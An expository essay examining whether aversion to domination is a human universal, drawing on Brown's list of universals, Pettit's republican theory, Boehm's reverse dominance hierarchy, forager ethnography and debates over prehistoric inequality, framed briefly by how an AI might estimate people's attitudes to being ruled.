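# Do humans universally resist domination, and could an AI rely on it?

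## What aversion to domination means, and what would make it universal

Aversion to being dominated is a motive to avoid or end one's own subjection to another's power. Many anthropologists and psychologists think that people everywhere have it, and that they act on it by mocking, deserting or ganging up on anyone who tries to rule them. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm built a theory of hunter-gatherer politics on this idea. Sceptics point to the long record of slavery, kingship and popular dictators. The dispute matters in practice now that people are handing decisions to artificial intelligence. An AI that infers what people want from their behaviour will produce some estimate of how they feel about being ruled, and it may act on that estimate.

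The best-known form of the claim that humans universally resist domination is the item "resistance to abuse of power, to dominance" in a list of human universals by Donald E. Brown, an anthropologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In 1989 Brown compiled hundreds of traits that, as far as the record showed, every known people shared, and he published them in his 1991 book *Human Universals*. The psychologist Steven Pinker brought the list to a much wider public by reprinting it as an appendix to *The Blank Slate* (2002). The item on dominance appears in a supplement at the end of that appendix, among the traits Brown added after 1989.

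### What Brown's list records

According to the appendix's headnote, the list consists mainly of "surface" universals, which are patterns of behaviour and speech that ethnographers noted. It leaves out deeper features of the mind that only theory or experiment reveals, traits with a few known exceptions, and traits that appear only under certain conditions. This description fits the 1989 list better than the supplement, which includes "mentalese", a supposed inner language of thought that no fieldworker could observe. So it is hard to be sure whether the line about dominance reports conduct that ethnographers saw or a disposition that Brown inferred. "Resistance" normally refers to conduct, but the appendix doesn't define it or list the societies.

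The wording also combines two objections. People may object to the abuse of power, as when a chief keeps the tribute meant for a feast, without objecting to chiefs. Objecting to dominance itself is a much stronger attitude. The same supplement also includes "dominance/submission", and the older list includes "leaders" and "oligarchy (de facto)", which is rule by a few in practice, whatever the official arrangement. These entries don't contradict the one about resistance, since people can only resist dominance where somebody attempts it. But the list supports the view that people everywhere submit about as well as the view that they everywhere resist.

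Brown (2004) conceded in *Human universals, human nature & human culture* that nobody can know the conditions in all societies, so every claim of universality rests on a sample, and that most of the sampling had not been rigorous. In a later essay looking back at the book *Human Universals (1991)*, Brown said that a new edition would have to rethink the Oedipus complex, which the list treats the same way as tool making. One experienced anthropologist's judgement is a reason to take the claim about dominance seriously, but the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

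### Dominance, prestige and domination

Researchers who study animal and human behaviour use "dominance" for rank or influence that an individual gains by force, threat or control over what others need. In *Dominance in Humans*, Zeng, Cheng and Henrich describe subordinates who give way because they fear that a dominant individual will harm them or withhold benefits. Prestige is rank or influence that others grant freely. In *The evolution of prestige*, Henrich and Gil-White (2001) argued that people defer to the skilled in return for the chance to stay close and learn from them. A band that follows its best hunter's advice is therefore not a counterexample to the claim that people dislike being dominated.

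In practice prestige can turn into dominance. An admired leader gathers loyal followers, and as Zeng and colleagues point out, those followers give the leader the means to punish the disloyal. In larger societies admiration can also bring wealth and office, which a leader can use to coerce people. People who at first deferred freely may then be unable to stop.

Philosophers use "domination" to describe the position of the person under another's power. The standard account comes from Philip Pettit, a political philosopher at Princeton who works in the republican tradition that goes back to ancient Rome. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines interference with a choice as removing an option, replacing it with another (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. A person suffers domination in a choice when another agent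 has the power to interfere in it at will, or nearly so, even if that agent never uses the power. Pettit's example is an employer who can fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets the worker say anything at election time. The worker speaks freely in one sense, but only with the employer's permission.

The older version of the example is the kindly master. On the republican view, a slaver who chooses to leave the enslaved alone still dominates them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Domination*, 2018). The American colonists of the 1760s felt this way about their own situation, as Pettit recalls in an interview with the magazine Persuasion. The British Parliament had repealed the Stamp Act, a tax the colonists hated, but it also passed an act declaring its right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. The colonists went on complaining, now about the declared right.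 Their complaints show that some people object to unused power, but not how common the objection is.

Critics reply that the definition covers too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects their examples, including a gentle giant who could overpower almost anyone and a devoted nurse who could infect a wound instead of cleaning it. If the mere ability to interfere is enough, everybody dominates somebody and the complaint loses its force. Some critics would count only actual or attempted interference. Defenders answer that domination depends on what a person can do with impunity, so a law against abuse reduces the nurse's power even though the nurse is still physically able to cause harm. Pettit adds that people have enough protection, in the choices that matter for a decent life in their society, when they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

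The dispute matters for the empirical claim. If the claim is that people mind every power others hold over them, it is easy to refute, because nobody does. The version worth testing is that people dislike being under power that is both unchecked and serious.

### Four attitudes that look alike

A villager complains about a headman who takes the largest share of the meat and can expel anyone from the village. Four attitudes could explain the complaint, and we can tell them apart by changing the arrangement.

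- If the headman shares the meat equally but keeps the power to expel, a villager who dislikes inequality has less to complain about. A villager who dislikes domination has as much as before.
- If a gentler headman takes over with the same powers, the change satisfies a villager who disliked that particular ruler.
- If the villager becomes headman, a wish to dominate others is satisfied. So is the wish not to be dominated, which makes this change a poor test.
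- If a council can veto expulsions, the villager who wanted not to be dominated has what they wanted, and the villager who wanted the headman's job does not.

Researchers have often treated the dislike of domination and the dislike of inequality as the same thing, especially when writing about foragers. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, argue against this. They find that societies with a reputation for equality are often unequal in seven areas, including leadership, gender and reproduction, and that their members do not consistently favour equal outcomes. They argue that these societies are distinctive because most individuals manage to secure their own resources, status and autonomy, which people can want for themselves without caring whether everyone has the same.

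The dislike of inequality also has limits. *Rank reversal aversion inhibits redistribution across societies* describes a game in which people decide whether to move money from a richer stranger to a poorer one. They were twice as likely to refuse when the transfer would have made the poorer person the richer of the two, and Tibetan herders were especially unwilling to reverse a ranking. Somebody who protects an existing ranking may still hate taking orders.

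Dislike of a ruler often depends on what the ruler is likely to do. The political theorist Ian Shapiro, whose example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, notes that in the 1950s Senator Joseph McCarthy had the same power over right-wing Americans as over left-wing ones, but the left had far more reason to fear him. If only the left minded, then people objected to McCarthy's aims much more than to the amount of power he had. People can also want to dominate others while not wanting to be dominated themselves, and some of the colonists who protested against Parliament's unchecked power owned slaves.

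The philosopher Niko Kolodny suggests that the deeper complaint is about rank. As Pettit describes this view, which he disputes, people object to being ranked below others, and that can happen even when no one has the power to interfere with them. Someone who resents a sneer from a powerless neighbour has Kolodny's complaint but not Pettit's. Field reports of people humbling a boaster are consistent with either view.

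### Motive and behaviour

A person can hate being dominated and still submit. In Zeng and colleagues' account, subordinates grant dominants their privileges "with resistance when possible", but resistance often isn't possible. More generally, Brown says that people's conduct can differ from a motive they hold because they have several motives at once and what they do is a compromise among them. People who fast together, for example, ignore their hunger to keep each other's approval. It would be wrong to conclude that they aren't hungry, and it may be the same mistake to conclude that people who obey are content.

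A society can lack a behaviour even though its members still have the disposition behind it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites the Northern Aché of Paraguay, who seem to have lost lullabies after their population shrank several times. The psychological mechanisms for making and responding to lullabies still look universal. Similarly, people in a society with no visible resistance to its rulers may still have an aversion to domination.

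Joining a revolt does not show that someone is averse to domination either, because people also join for pay, out of loyalty to relatives, or because they intend to rule afterwards.

Domination can also go unnoticed. Pettit describes someone who learns only afterwards that another person had power over them, and so was never afraid. Nobody can feel an aversion to a power they have not noticed, though they may have a standing preference against it that would emerge if they found out. Adaptive preference, in which people adjust their wishes to what their situation allows, is a harder problem. Their submission may then be sincere, and a researcher has to decide whether the aversion has disappeared, is dormant or never existed.

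### What "universal" can mean

Brown's kinds of universal mostly concern societies. An absolute universal occurs among all known peoples. A statistical universal occurs in unrelated societies more often than chance would predict. For example, many unconnected languages name the pupil of the eye with a word for a little person. A conditional universal takes an if-then form. Brown compares it to a callus. Not everyone has calluses, but the mechanism that forms them under sustained friction is universal.

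Something can be true of every society without being true of every person in it. Every society has music, as Brown notes, but plenty of people never make any. Resistance would likewise be an absolute universal even if each society had only a few stubborn people who stood up to bullies while the rest looked on. The evidence for resistance in every society differs from the evidence for resistance in every person.

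| Meaning of "universal" | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Every society has it | Fieldworkers who look for opposition to domineering people find it in every society of a broad sample | One well-described society where nobody objects, in public or in private |
| Unrelated societies have it more often than chance predicts | Similar practices against bullies among peoples with no contact or common descent | The practices cluster among neighbours, as borrowing would produce |
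| Every person has it | Individuals of all temperaments give something up to escape another's control | Adults who know the alternatives and face no penalty, yet choose subjection for its own sake |
| Most people have it | Large majorities in many populations prefer a checked ruler to an unchecked one who would treat them equally well | The majority reverses from one population to the next |
| Everyone has a capacity that some conditions bring out | People who had accepted a boss start to resist once they can safely leave | The stated conditions hold, and neither resistance nor resentment appears |

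The version in the last row is the most plausible and the easiest to abuse, because a defender can explain away any population that doesn't resist by saying the right conditions were missing. The claim has content only if its defenders name those conditions before they look at the evidence.

In *Psychological Universals: What Are They and How Can We Know?* (2005), the psychologists Ara Norenzayan and Steven Heine distinguish three levels of universality for mental traits. An existential universal is a capacity that people in all cultures have, though they may use it for different purposes. A functional universal serves the same purpose everywhere, though people in some cultures use it more readily. An accessibility universal serves the same purpose everywhere, and people in all cultures use it equally readily.

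Suppose that researchers in ten countries put volunteers under an overbearing supervisor and measure what they give up to get free. Equal reactions in all ten would support the accessibility level. If volunteers everywhere tried to get free but some needed far more provocation, that would rule out the accessibility level but not the functional one. If resentment led volunteers to escape in some countries and to compete for the supervisor's job in others, only the existential level would remain possible. A country where volunteers showed no capacity for resentment, however much they were provoked, would rule out that level too.

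Claims of this sort have had mixed results when tested more widely. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that an international team studied 20 languages and found no single ranking of the senses by how well people communicate about them. Western writers since Aristotle had assumed that sight and hearing rank highest everywhere and smell lowest. The five dimensions that psychologists use to describe personality hold up in rich industrial countries, but the personalities of the Tsimane, forager-farmers in Bolivia, vary along two. Even the large standard samples have weaknesses. One covers 186 societies, but it leaves out much of human diversity, and its societies are not fully independent of one another.

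### Forecast and value

Someone can rely on the claim that humans universally resist domination either as a forecast, expecting that people will resist, or as a value, assuming that people do not want to be dominated, whether or not they resist.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes warehouse and delivery workers supervised by algorithms that set their workloads, cut their hours and can even dismiss them. The workers typically cannot contest these decisions. If they say nothing, a manager who relies on the forecast that people resist domination will conclude that all is well. A manager who relies instead on the value people place on not being dominated will suspect that they want a way to appeal, and will ask them in a way that makes it safe to answer.

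Testing the forecast that people will resist domination requires evidence about how often they resist, under what conditions, and how much they give up to do so. Whether they value freedom from domination is harder to establish because it requires evidence about their motives, but even many cases of submission under threat would be weak evidence against it. Pettit's objection to domination doesn't depend on either kind of evidence, because on his account a dominated person is in a bad position even if they never notice or mind.

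The two possible errors also differ in how much harm they do. If a constitution's designers count on the public to stop a tyrant and the public does not act, there may be no other safeguard. Wrongly assuming that people want a check on power usually does less harm, because it gives them a veto they did not care to have. It still does some harm, since a congregation that would gladly follow one trusted leader unchecked has a grievance against an outsider who insists on a committee.

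## How egalitarian foragers keep anyone from taking control

The best-known evidence that people resist domination comes from nomadic foragers, who hunt and gather in bands of roughly 30 to 50 people and have no chief with the power to command. For decades anthropologists explained the lack of chiefs by circumstances. People who carry everything they own can't accumulate wealth, and a would-be ruler can't gain a following when the neighbours keep changing. If circumstances fully explain the lack of chiefs, we can learn little from these bands about what their members want.

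In a 1993 article, Boehm argued that what members want matters a great deal to whether a group stays egalitarian. P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* reprints the core of the argument. Boehm points out that many small farming and herding communities are egalitarian too, so the nomadic hunting life can't be the general explanation. Like the bands, these communities are small and their members disapprove of bossiness. Boehm concluded that such groups keep themselves equal on purpose.

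### Boehm's reverse dominance hierarchy

Boehm (1999), in *Hierarchy in the Forest*, developed the theory at book length. It starts with what Boehm calls an upstart, who may be a bully, a hunter who keeps too much meat, a man who takes someone else's wife by force, or a respected leader who begins to give orders. The rest of the band are frightened and angry. Any one of them alone might well give in, but by gossiping in private they learn whether the others are angry too. They can act together because they agree that bullying is wrong, much as they agree that theft is wrong. Boehm calls a group with such shared values a moral community. Once its members unite, they are stronger than any individual, and they dominate the upstart.

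Boehm therefore calls the arrangement a reverse dominance hierarchy. Some colleagues, including David Erdal and Andrew Whiten, disputed the name, but it captures the main claim that equality in a band lasts only as long as its members keep working to maintain it.

The sanctions usually start mild. People greet the upstart (in most recorded cases a man) coolly, criticise him, or laugh at him. When some Paliyan men in India tried to take charge during a crisis by invoking the gods, the others mocked both the men and the gods. When a Hadza man in Tanzania tried to get others to work for him, they found it funny. If ridicule fails, people can disobey. The Arapaho of North America let one discredited chief keep his title but ignored whatever he said. People can also move away from a leader, as Batek foragers in Malaysia moved away from belligerent men. Or they can send the offender away. The Aranda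 in Australia banished an older man for several weeks because he had tried to usurp other people's ritual rights.

Bands reserve killing for people who frighten them too much for anything else to work. A relative of the dead man might take revenge, so the band often asks one of his own kinsmen to kill him. The Iliaura in Australia instead handed over a man who was "very quarrelsome and strong in magic" to a neighbouring people's vengeance party. Boehm reports executions of aggressive or domineering people among Inuit, other Native American, Aboriginal Australian and African foragers. The excerpts on the P2P Foundation page add a South American case, in which the Yaruro killed a chief for making his own deals with outsiders.

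Foragers can keep anyone from taking control without being gentle or modest by temperament. Boehm's "ambivalence model" holds that the same people are disposed to dominate others, to submit to someone stronger, and to resent having submitted. Which disposition they act on depends on the situation. Arapaho chiefs had to be forceful with white outsiders and humble at home, and they reportedly hated having to be humble. In Boehm's view, the same human nature can therefore support both despotic kingdoms and egalitarian bands, and hierarchy is as natural as equality.

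The anthropologist Robert Kelly rejects part of this. He thinks that inequality arises because people compete to leave descendants, and denies that they have an inborn tendency to dominate. Boehm replies that in animals that live in groups this competition is often face to face, and that natural selection then favours inborn tendencies to threaten and to give way. Field reports can't settle whether these tendencies are inherited. They can show whether people behave as the model predicts, but a model that allows for dominance, submission and resentment can fit almost any society. Boehm makes it testable by claiming that nomadic foragers who live in small bands are egalitarian everywhere, while a handful of settled foragers are not.

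### How the !Kung cool a hunter's heart

Boehm's richest example comes from the anthropologist Richard Lee, who lived with the !Kung, a San people of the Kalahari Desert. A !Kung man who has killed a large animal is not supposed to announce it. He sits down in silence until somebody asks what he saw that day, then answers that he is no good at hunting and saw nothing, or maybe just something tiny. The other man smiles to himself because he now knows the hunter has killed something big. When the others come to carry the meat home, they complain loudly that they gave up a nice day in the shade and he has dragged them all this way for a pile of bones.

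One of Lee's informants, a famous healer, said that a young man who kills a lot of meat comes to think of himself as a chief and of everyone else as his servants, and that someday his pride will make him kill somebody. So people call his meat worthless, he said, to "cool his heart and make him gentle."

The healer gave two different reasons. He objected to being thought of as a servant, which is a complaint about rank, and he feared a killing, which is a complaint about power. That fear is sensible when the man hunts large animals for a living. But this is only one man's explanation of why his neighbours tease each other, and some of them may simply have been jealous.

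The !Kung also have a rule that keeps good hunters from controlling the meat. The owner of the first arrow to hit an animal gets credit for the kill and shares out the meat among the households. Men frequently swap arrows, so the owner is often someone other than the hunter and may not even have been there. Boehm interprets the rule as a way of removing the temptation to dominate. But sharing also protects everyone against bad luck. Even a good hunter often comes home with nothing, and a household that gives meat away this week may need some next week. People who didn't object to having a boss could still want that insurance, so insulting the meat is better evidence for Boehm's view than sharing it.

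### What Boehm's survey can support

Boehm began his survey in 1981 at Harvard's Tozzer Library and went through reports on hundreds of small societies, including foragers, farmers and herders. He used any relevant source he found instead of drawing a sample, because descriptions of how people deal with domineering neighbours are rare. As a check, he also looked for small societies in which one person had substantial authority over the rest.

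Among foragers who were still nomadic, Boehm found individuals who terrorised a band for a time, but he found no lasting system of rule. In the most awkward case, early Scandinavian explorers in Greenland described a physically powerful shaman who had killed repeatedly and whose neighbours treated him with great "respect". Nobody had stopped him. Boehm counts this as the one unresolved abuse of power in the material and accepts that it bears on whether his theory is false. The explorers didn't stay long, so we don't know whether the band dealt with him later.

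In several hundred accounts of foragers, Boehm found only a handful that describe a political crisis in detail, and many of his cases rest on a sentence or two. His explanations are that much social control is subtle and happens before anyone misbehaves, that fieldworkers rarely stay more than a year or two, and that colonial governments discouraged executions. These are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to test. A band that punishes an upstart confirms it, and so does a peaceful band, because its potential upstarts are assumed to have been afraid of punishment. The survey shows that people on several continents use these sanctions, but not how often somebody gets away with bullying the neighbours, because Boehm couldn't count the cases that nobody wrote down.

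Some of the cases may also be about something other than domination. The Apache stopped following Geronimo when his campaigns had become close to suicidal, and Alaskan whalers replaced a boat leader after a season without a kill. Those are complaints about results. (Boehm says as much about the whalers.)

It is harder to tell whether the Utku Inuit in Canada were resisting control when they shunned the anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived in one of their bands as an adopted daughter. When visiting sportsmen who had ruined one of the band's two canoes wanted to borrow the other, Briggs angrily told them how much the Utku depended on it. The Utku then avoided her for months. Briggs attributed this to their fear of anger, which they regard as deep and dangerous. Boehm adds that she had tried to make a decision for the whole band. He thinks both explanations can be true, and perhaps they are.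 But the Utku also kept their distance from Niqi, a bad-tempered and stingy woman who, as Boehm concedes, had little interest in controlling anybody. So we can't conclude from shunning alone that the person shunned had tried to rule.

### Woodburn on the freedom to leave

A person who can walk away from a bully doesn't need a coalition. The ability to leave is central to the work of James Woodburn, an anthropologist who studied the Hadza. He agreed with Boehm that foragers assert their equality deliberately, but paid more attention to the economic arrangements that allow each of them to do so.

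*Fiercely Egalitarian* (Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of forager society that Woodburn distinguished in 1982. People in immediate-return societies eat food soon after they get it, and they own little. In delayed-return societies, people put work into things that benefit them later, such as stored food. They have property to protect and commitments to each other that they can't easily drop. Men may also hold rights over their female relatives, whom they can give in marriage.

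In an immediate-return society, it is hard for anyone to make others dependent on them. Land and raw materials are open to all, so nobody has to please an owner to eat. Children learn to hunt or gather by watching, so they owe nothing to a master. The Hadza traditionally moved camp every two to five weeks, and individuals could join another camp whenever they liked. Woodburn wrote that moving "involves no loss of property and no sacrifice of any important interests". If a man started giving orders, the people around him might soon leave.

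Hadza men also carry bows and poisoned arrows. However strong or popular a man is, someone he has threatened can shoot him from ambush or while he sleeps, at little risk. Such killings are rare, but the possibility makes people careful. A man with a poisoned arrow can act alone, whereas Boehm's coalition can deter a bully only if its members trust one another to act.

Sharing could bring dependence back, since hungry people need the goodwill of those who have food. Demand sharing helps prevent this. Laws (2022) explains in *Egalitarianism* that under this custom, anyone may claim a share of what others have produced or gathered. The receiver takes it as a right and so owes the giver no obedience. Givers keep some freedom too, because they can refuse a demand or hide what they have to avoid being asked. Laws notes that hiding things risks leaving wealth with a favoured few. The !Kung reduce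 this risk by exchanging gifts with partners in other bands, which gives people a reason to visit and see what their partners have.

If Woodburn is right, resistance depends on the means people have, and it may fade when they lose them, however they feel about being dominated. Two of the cases that Thomson and colleagues cite fit this. When some !Kung settled down, centralised leadership and differences in wealth appeared among them. When Lanoh foragers in Malaysia moved into larger settlements in the late twentieth century, competition for leadership increased, and elders began to exert more influence over the decisions of women and younger men, saying that this was necessary for unity and security. People may have come to value that security, or they may have still resented taking orders but been less able to resist. We can't tell which from the change in their politics, though it seems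 unlikely that people who had hated taking orders stopped minding within a generation.

### Comparing four African peoples

To find out whether different egalitarian peoples use the same practices, Thomson and colleagues searched eHRAF World Cultures, a database of ethnographic texts whose paragraphs can be searched by topic. Their first search covered hunter-gatherers worldwide under two topics, one on prestige and status and one on social stratification, and returned 1,280 paragraphs about 73 cultures. Thomson coded 400 of these and found little about equality. More of them described some kind of hierarchy.

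The researchers suspect that the search terms did not give a balanced picture. This is plausible, because people are more likely to write about stratification in societies that have it. The search also included settled foragers, whom Boehm does not claim are egalitarian. Even so, the search was the only part of the study with a worldwide sample, and it does not support the idea that foragers in general are egalitarian.

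The first search had also suggested that African foragers were among the most consistently egalitarian, and the second search covered only them. Its eleven topics included community heads, social control and the accumulation of wealth, and covered both ranked and unranked societies. This gave 666 paragraphs from 73 documents about four peoples: the Mbuti of the Ituri rainforest in Congo, the San of southern Africa, the Hadza, and the Okiek of Kenya and northern Tanzania, who traditionally hunted, gathered and traded honey. Most of the fieldwork took place between 1950 and 1985.

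Thomson sorted the practices in these paragraphs into six mechanisms and marked whether each paragraph mentioned each mechanism, denied it or did neither. She dropped 123 paragraphs that addressed none of the six, which left 543. For each people, the table gives the percentage of remaining paragraphs that mention each mechanism, with the number of paragraphs at the top.

| Mechanism | Mbuti (160) | San (307) | Hadza (33) | Okiek (43) |
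|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving camp, or leaving it | 24 | 30 | 48 | 5 |
| Open access to resources and roles | 29 | 41 | 21 | 26 |
| Sharing and other transfers | 24 | 36 | 30 | 19 |
| Leadership without coercion | 28 | 53 | 58 | 72 |
| Decision making and disputes | 46 | 31 | 48 | 47 |
| Reinforcing social norms | 72 | 45 | 48 | 30 |

These numbers measure how often ethnographers wrote about a practice, which is a poor guide to how often people engaged in it. The Okiek have the highest figure for leadership, yet Thomson and colleagues conclude that they have the weakest levelling of the four. The Okiek paragraphs in the row on sharing and other transfers describe trade and don't discuss sharing. The groups of paragraphs are also small, and the Okiek figure for moving camp represents only two.

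According to the ethnographies, none of the four peoples has chiefs who can command, and all four act against leaders who become too assertive, though in different ways. The Mbuti and San reach group decisions by consensus and punish offenders together, with mockery, songs about the person's behaviour and, if necessary, ostracism. An Mbuti with a grievance can stand in the middle of the camp and harangue everyone present. The Mbuti may exaggerate their ridicule until the victim joins in the laughter, which helps to prevent a grudge. The Hadza rely more on leaving and on the threat of poisoned arrows. Woodburn wrote that they had no procedure for making joint decisions, but he may be overstating this, since one of Thomson's co-authors has seen Hadza deliberate as a group.

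Among the Okiek, male lineages control rights to forest products, above all honey, and hives and livestock pass down the male line. Councils settle disputes and set compensation. The elder who announces a council's decision is not a chief and can't act for everyone. But the council can put pressure on people, and so can those who control access to the honey. Leaving is also harder for an Okiek, because people regard a stranger as a potential enemy. This is roughly what Woodburn predicted for a delayed-return society.

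The result is mixed for Boehm's theory. Thomson and colleagues write that people in all three immediate-return groups formed "morally unified coalitions" against hierarchical behaviour, but their summary of the practices lists ridicule and group disapproval only for the Mbuti and San. There is evidence that all four peoples objected to bosses, but good evidence that a coalition enforced the objection in only two of them.

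The researchers acknowledge the study's limits. They chose these four peoples because they had been so influential in theories of egalitarian society, so it isn't surprising that the practices those theories describe turned up. Many of the fieldworkers knew each other's ideas and may have looked for the same things. Ethnographers are more likely to report a levelling mechanism than to report that a people lacks one. Both coders were British undergraduates, who may have shared preconceptions. They agreed on 81.4% of the coding in the tenth of the paragraphs that both read. Some of that agreement could be chance, since two people who each marked a mechanism as present in a random third of paragraphs would agree on more than half.

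The study makes borrowing an unlikely explanation for these practices. The four peoples have no recent common ancestry, and the practices don't always spread to neighbors. The Hadza trade and intermarry with Datoga herders, but Datoga elders hold formal authority, wealth passes down through families, and the eldest sons of household heads have strong influence over the young people of the homestead. It would be useful to know how those young people view this arrangement.

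### Who is protected, and from whom

In Boehm's account, a band protects only its "main political actors" from domination, and in many bands these are the adult men who head households. Kankoat, an Ona forager from Tierra del Fuego, told a visiting scientist that the Ona had many chiefs: "The men are all captains and all the women are sailors." Foragers condemn bullying outside the family, but within it one person can have authority over another, and hunters tend to dominate their wives, though the extent varies a good deal.

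In a story about the Netsilik Inuit, people asked a shaman to stop a violent snowstorm. He answered that his spirit, acting through him, needed to have sex with two girls. One girl's husband refused, and the other girl's father agreed. Boehm tells the story to show how a shaman could abuse his power. In it, other people also decide for both girls, whose wishes play no part. An account like this can show that a man resisted a shaman's demand, but not whether a woman could resist her father's.

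Women in bands have some power. !Kung women sometimes become leaders, and Thomson and colleagues report that among one San people, the Ju/'hoansi, older women are especially likely to start public criticism. But only initiated Hadza men may eat the most sacred cuts of meat, and Okiek clan councils consist of men. The treatment of the young varies. Agta parents in the Philippines commonly arrange their children's marriages, while BaYaka parents in central Africa give their children tasks but may also uphold a child's right to refuse. The Mbuti rarely thrash anyone, but when they do it is a young person. Early ethnographers often paid little attention to women's politics, and male fieldworkers spent more of their time with men, so the record is weakest on the people most likely to be under someone else's control.

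Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden, two anthropologists who also co-wrote the study of the four African peoples, find egalitarian forager societies unequal in seven areas: gender, leadership, reproduction, bodily strength and skill, social connections, age and knowledge, and property and land. They would therefore call a society egalitarian when most individuals can secure resources, status and autonomy for themselves. On this view, the practices that keep people roughly equal, such as demand sharing and moving away, follow from self-interest.

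This proposal fits the evidence better than a general taste for fairness does. A !Kung man who belittles his rival's meat may be guarding his own standing, and could still be comfortable giving orders at home. The proposal is also consistent with Boehm's picture of people who would like to dominate but refuse to be dominated. But it weakens the evidence for a shared moral principle, because people who each defend their own autonomy can look, from outside, very much like people who believe that nobody should rule.

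The definition refers to "most individuals". In their draft commentary *Egalitarianism is not uniform*, Meliou and Ramoglou ask about the rest. They accept the account of motives but argue that favourable circumstances don't help everyone equally. A band may allow anyone to leave, but a woman with small children and no relatives elsewhere may be unable to. Anyone may speak in a discussion, but age, gender, kinship and reputation affect how much others listen. People with many connections benefit more from sharing. Disadvantages can also combine, so a young woman without kin is in a different position from young people or women in general. Meliou and Ramoglou offer no new field data, but they raise a serious objection to inferring that people are content because they stay.

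A coalition strong enough to stop a bully can also turn on someone harmless. During long discussions about where to move next, members put heavy pressure on a minority to accept what the majority wants. After a series of deaths, an Mbuti camp exiled someone it accused of witchcraft. In central Canada, Inuit killed an old woman and her sons because they believed she had used sorcery against a man who had rejected her. Boehm leaves witchcraft killings out of his count of political executions because the killers don't usually give political reasons, but their neighbours had just as much power over these victims. By Pettit's standard, a band that can punish its members at will dominates them.

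The usual defence of a band's control over its members is that they belong by choice, so they also obey its rules by choice. This is persuasive for a Hadza with friends in the next camp, who could move there. It is less persuasive in the Arctic, where, according to Boehm, living alone meant almost certain death. Outcasts there sometimes survived by founding colonies, but in one such colony a bully took the wives of two other men, and one of the husbands and another man killed him.

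## Foragers with chiefs and slaves, and the dispute over prehistory

The !Kung and the Hadza matter so much to claims about all humans because many scholars think that all our ancestors lived much as they do. Boehm wrote that humans were basically egalitarian until about 12,000 years ago, and that outside the family nobody dominated anybody. If that is right, people spent thousands of generations among neighbours who punished bullies, and evolution could have given all of us a dislike of being bossed. People who argue that all humans evolved an aversion to domination usually start from this picture of the past.

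*Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene* (Singh and Glowacki, 2022) describes a "nomadic-egalitarian model" of prehistory, in which people lived in bands of up to several dozen, moved often, stored little and grew no crops. It holds that people of similar age and sex were roughly equal, partly because there was little wealth to fight over and partly because of levelling mechanisms such as teasing and coordinated violence. The model goes back to *Man the Hunter*, a 1966 symposium in Chicago, and spread from there to evolutionary psychology, economics and popular history. Singh and Glowacki, anthropologists who had relied on the model themselves, now propose a "diverse histories" model. They think that between about 129,000 and 11,500 years ago some people lived in small, equal bands while others lived in large, settled communities with inherited rank.

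### Why recent foragers may mislead

Our knowledge of how foragers treat a bully comes from peoples whom outsiders met in the last few hundred years. By then farmers had taken much of the best land, including the Nile valley and the coast of South Africa. Two studies found no difference in plant growth between the places where foragers live and those where farmers live. But both left out industrial societies, which now occupy many of the great river valleys. They also counted rainforest as rich land, although much of what grows there is inedible wood.

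Farmers and states also changed the foragers who remained. By one estimate, the Mbuti got 60% of their calories by trading with farmers. The Penan of Borneo, whom outsiders long considered very primitive hunters, seem to have moved around to collect rattan, beeswax and edible birds' nests for Chinese traders.

The !Kung are the most awkward case for the older model because so much of it depends on them. In the 1920s, Tswana headmen took control of !Kung territory with state backing, and !Kung families became clients of Tswana and Herero herders. Before then, leadership seems to have been hereditary and open only to men. One observer wrote in 1928 that a leader had considerable influence over the community. In the 1950s, the anthropologist Lorna Marshall worked in one !Kung area and found that leaders there could not coerce anyone and mostly voiced what the group had agreed, though visitors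 were supposed to ask them before taking water.

The !Kung may once have had stronger leaders, who lost their role when outsiders took over, but that still falls short of domination. In the Kalahari, a leader who could refuse people water at will would have had power over their lives, but Singh and Glowacki cite no leader who used a waterhole that way.

Contact with states may have produced some of the equality among mobile foragers. Singh and Glowacki think it likely that some foragers became mobile to escape political domination, as some herders have. If so, these groups reveal little about Stone Age societies, though their flight is fairly strong evidence that their founders disliked being ruled, or at least being taxed and raided.

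Even mobile foragers are often less equal than the model implies. A comparison of 59 societies, 13 of them foragers, found that foragers also had coercive leaders, though less often than other peoples did. Wiessner (2022), in *Hunter-gatherers*, points to the Mardu of Australia's Western Desert, who live under constraints similar to those in the Kalahari. Their elaborate male initiations establish the dominance of elders over youths, and the elders may have several wives. Mobility and poverty are evidently not enough to make people equal.

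### What the sites show, and what ecology suggests

Singh and Glowacki list foragers in 34 regions who stayed in one place for all or much of the year. They lived on foods as different as salmon, wild cereals and bowhead whale. The Calusa of southern Florida grew almost nothing, yet they had a hereditary ruler who collected tribute and governed 50 to 60 villages in a domain larger than Switzerland.

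The list shows that chiefs, tribute and inherited rank don't depend on farming. It is weaker evidence about how common domination was. Only 17 of the 34 entries are marked for inequality, and the mark can mean large differences in wealth, formal ranks or coercive authority. Almost all of those 17 date from roughly the last 12,000 years. The oldest is a group of big-game hunters on the Russian Plain, from 18,000 years ago at the earliest.

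For earlier periods the argument depends on ecology. Recent foragers with dense, reliable food have tended to settle and live in large, unequal groups. People in Africa were using such food at 27 sites that date from about 130,000 to 40,000 years ago. Four of these sites have shell middens, solid deposits of discarded shell, which suggest that people there had come to depend on food from the coast. Singh and Glowacki infer that some of these people probably lived in large, unequal communities too.

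The sites show directly what people ate and, in a few places, that they seldom moved, but they don't show rank. Singh and Glowacki acknowledge that Africa has no evidence from this period as strong as the later burials in Europe. They say this is because fewer archaeologists have worked there and because the sea has risen about 120 metres since the peak of the last ice age, covering much of the old coastline. These are fair reasons for the lack of proof, but the conclusion still depends on the link between rich food and inequality. Half the settled foragers on their list have no mark for inequality, so the link is weak unless archaeologists have missed the signs.

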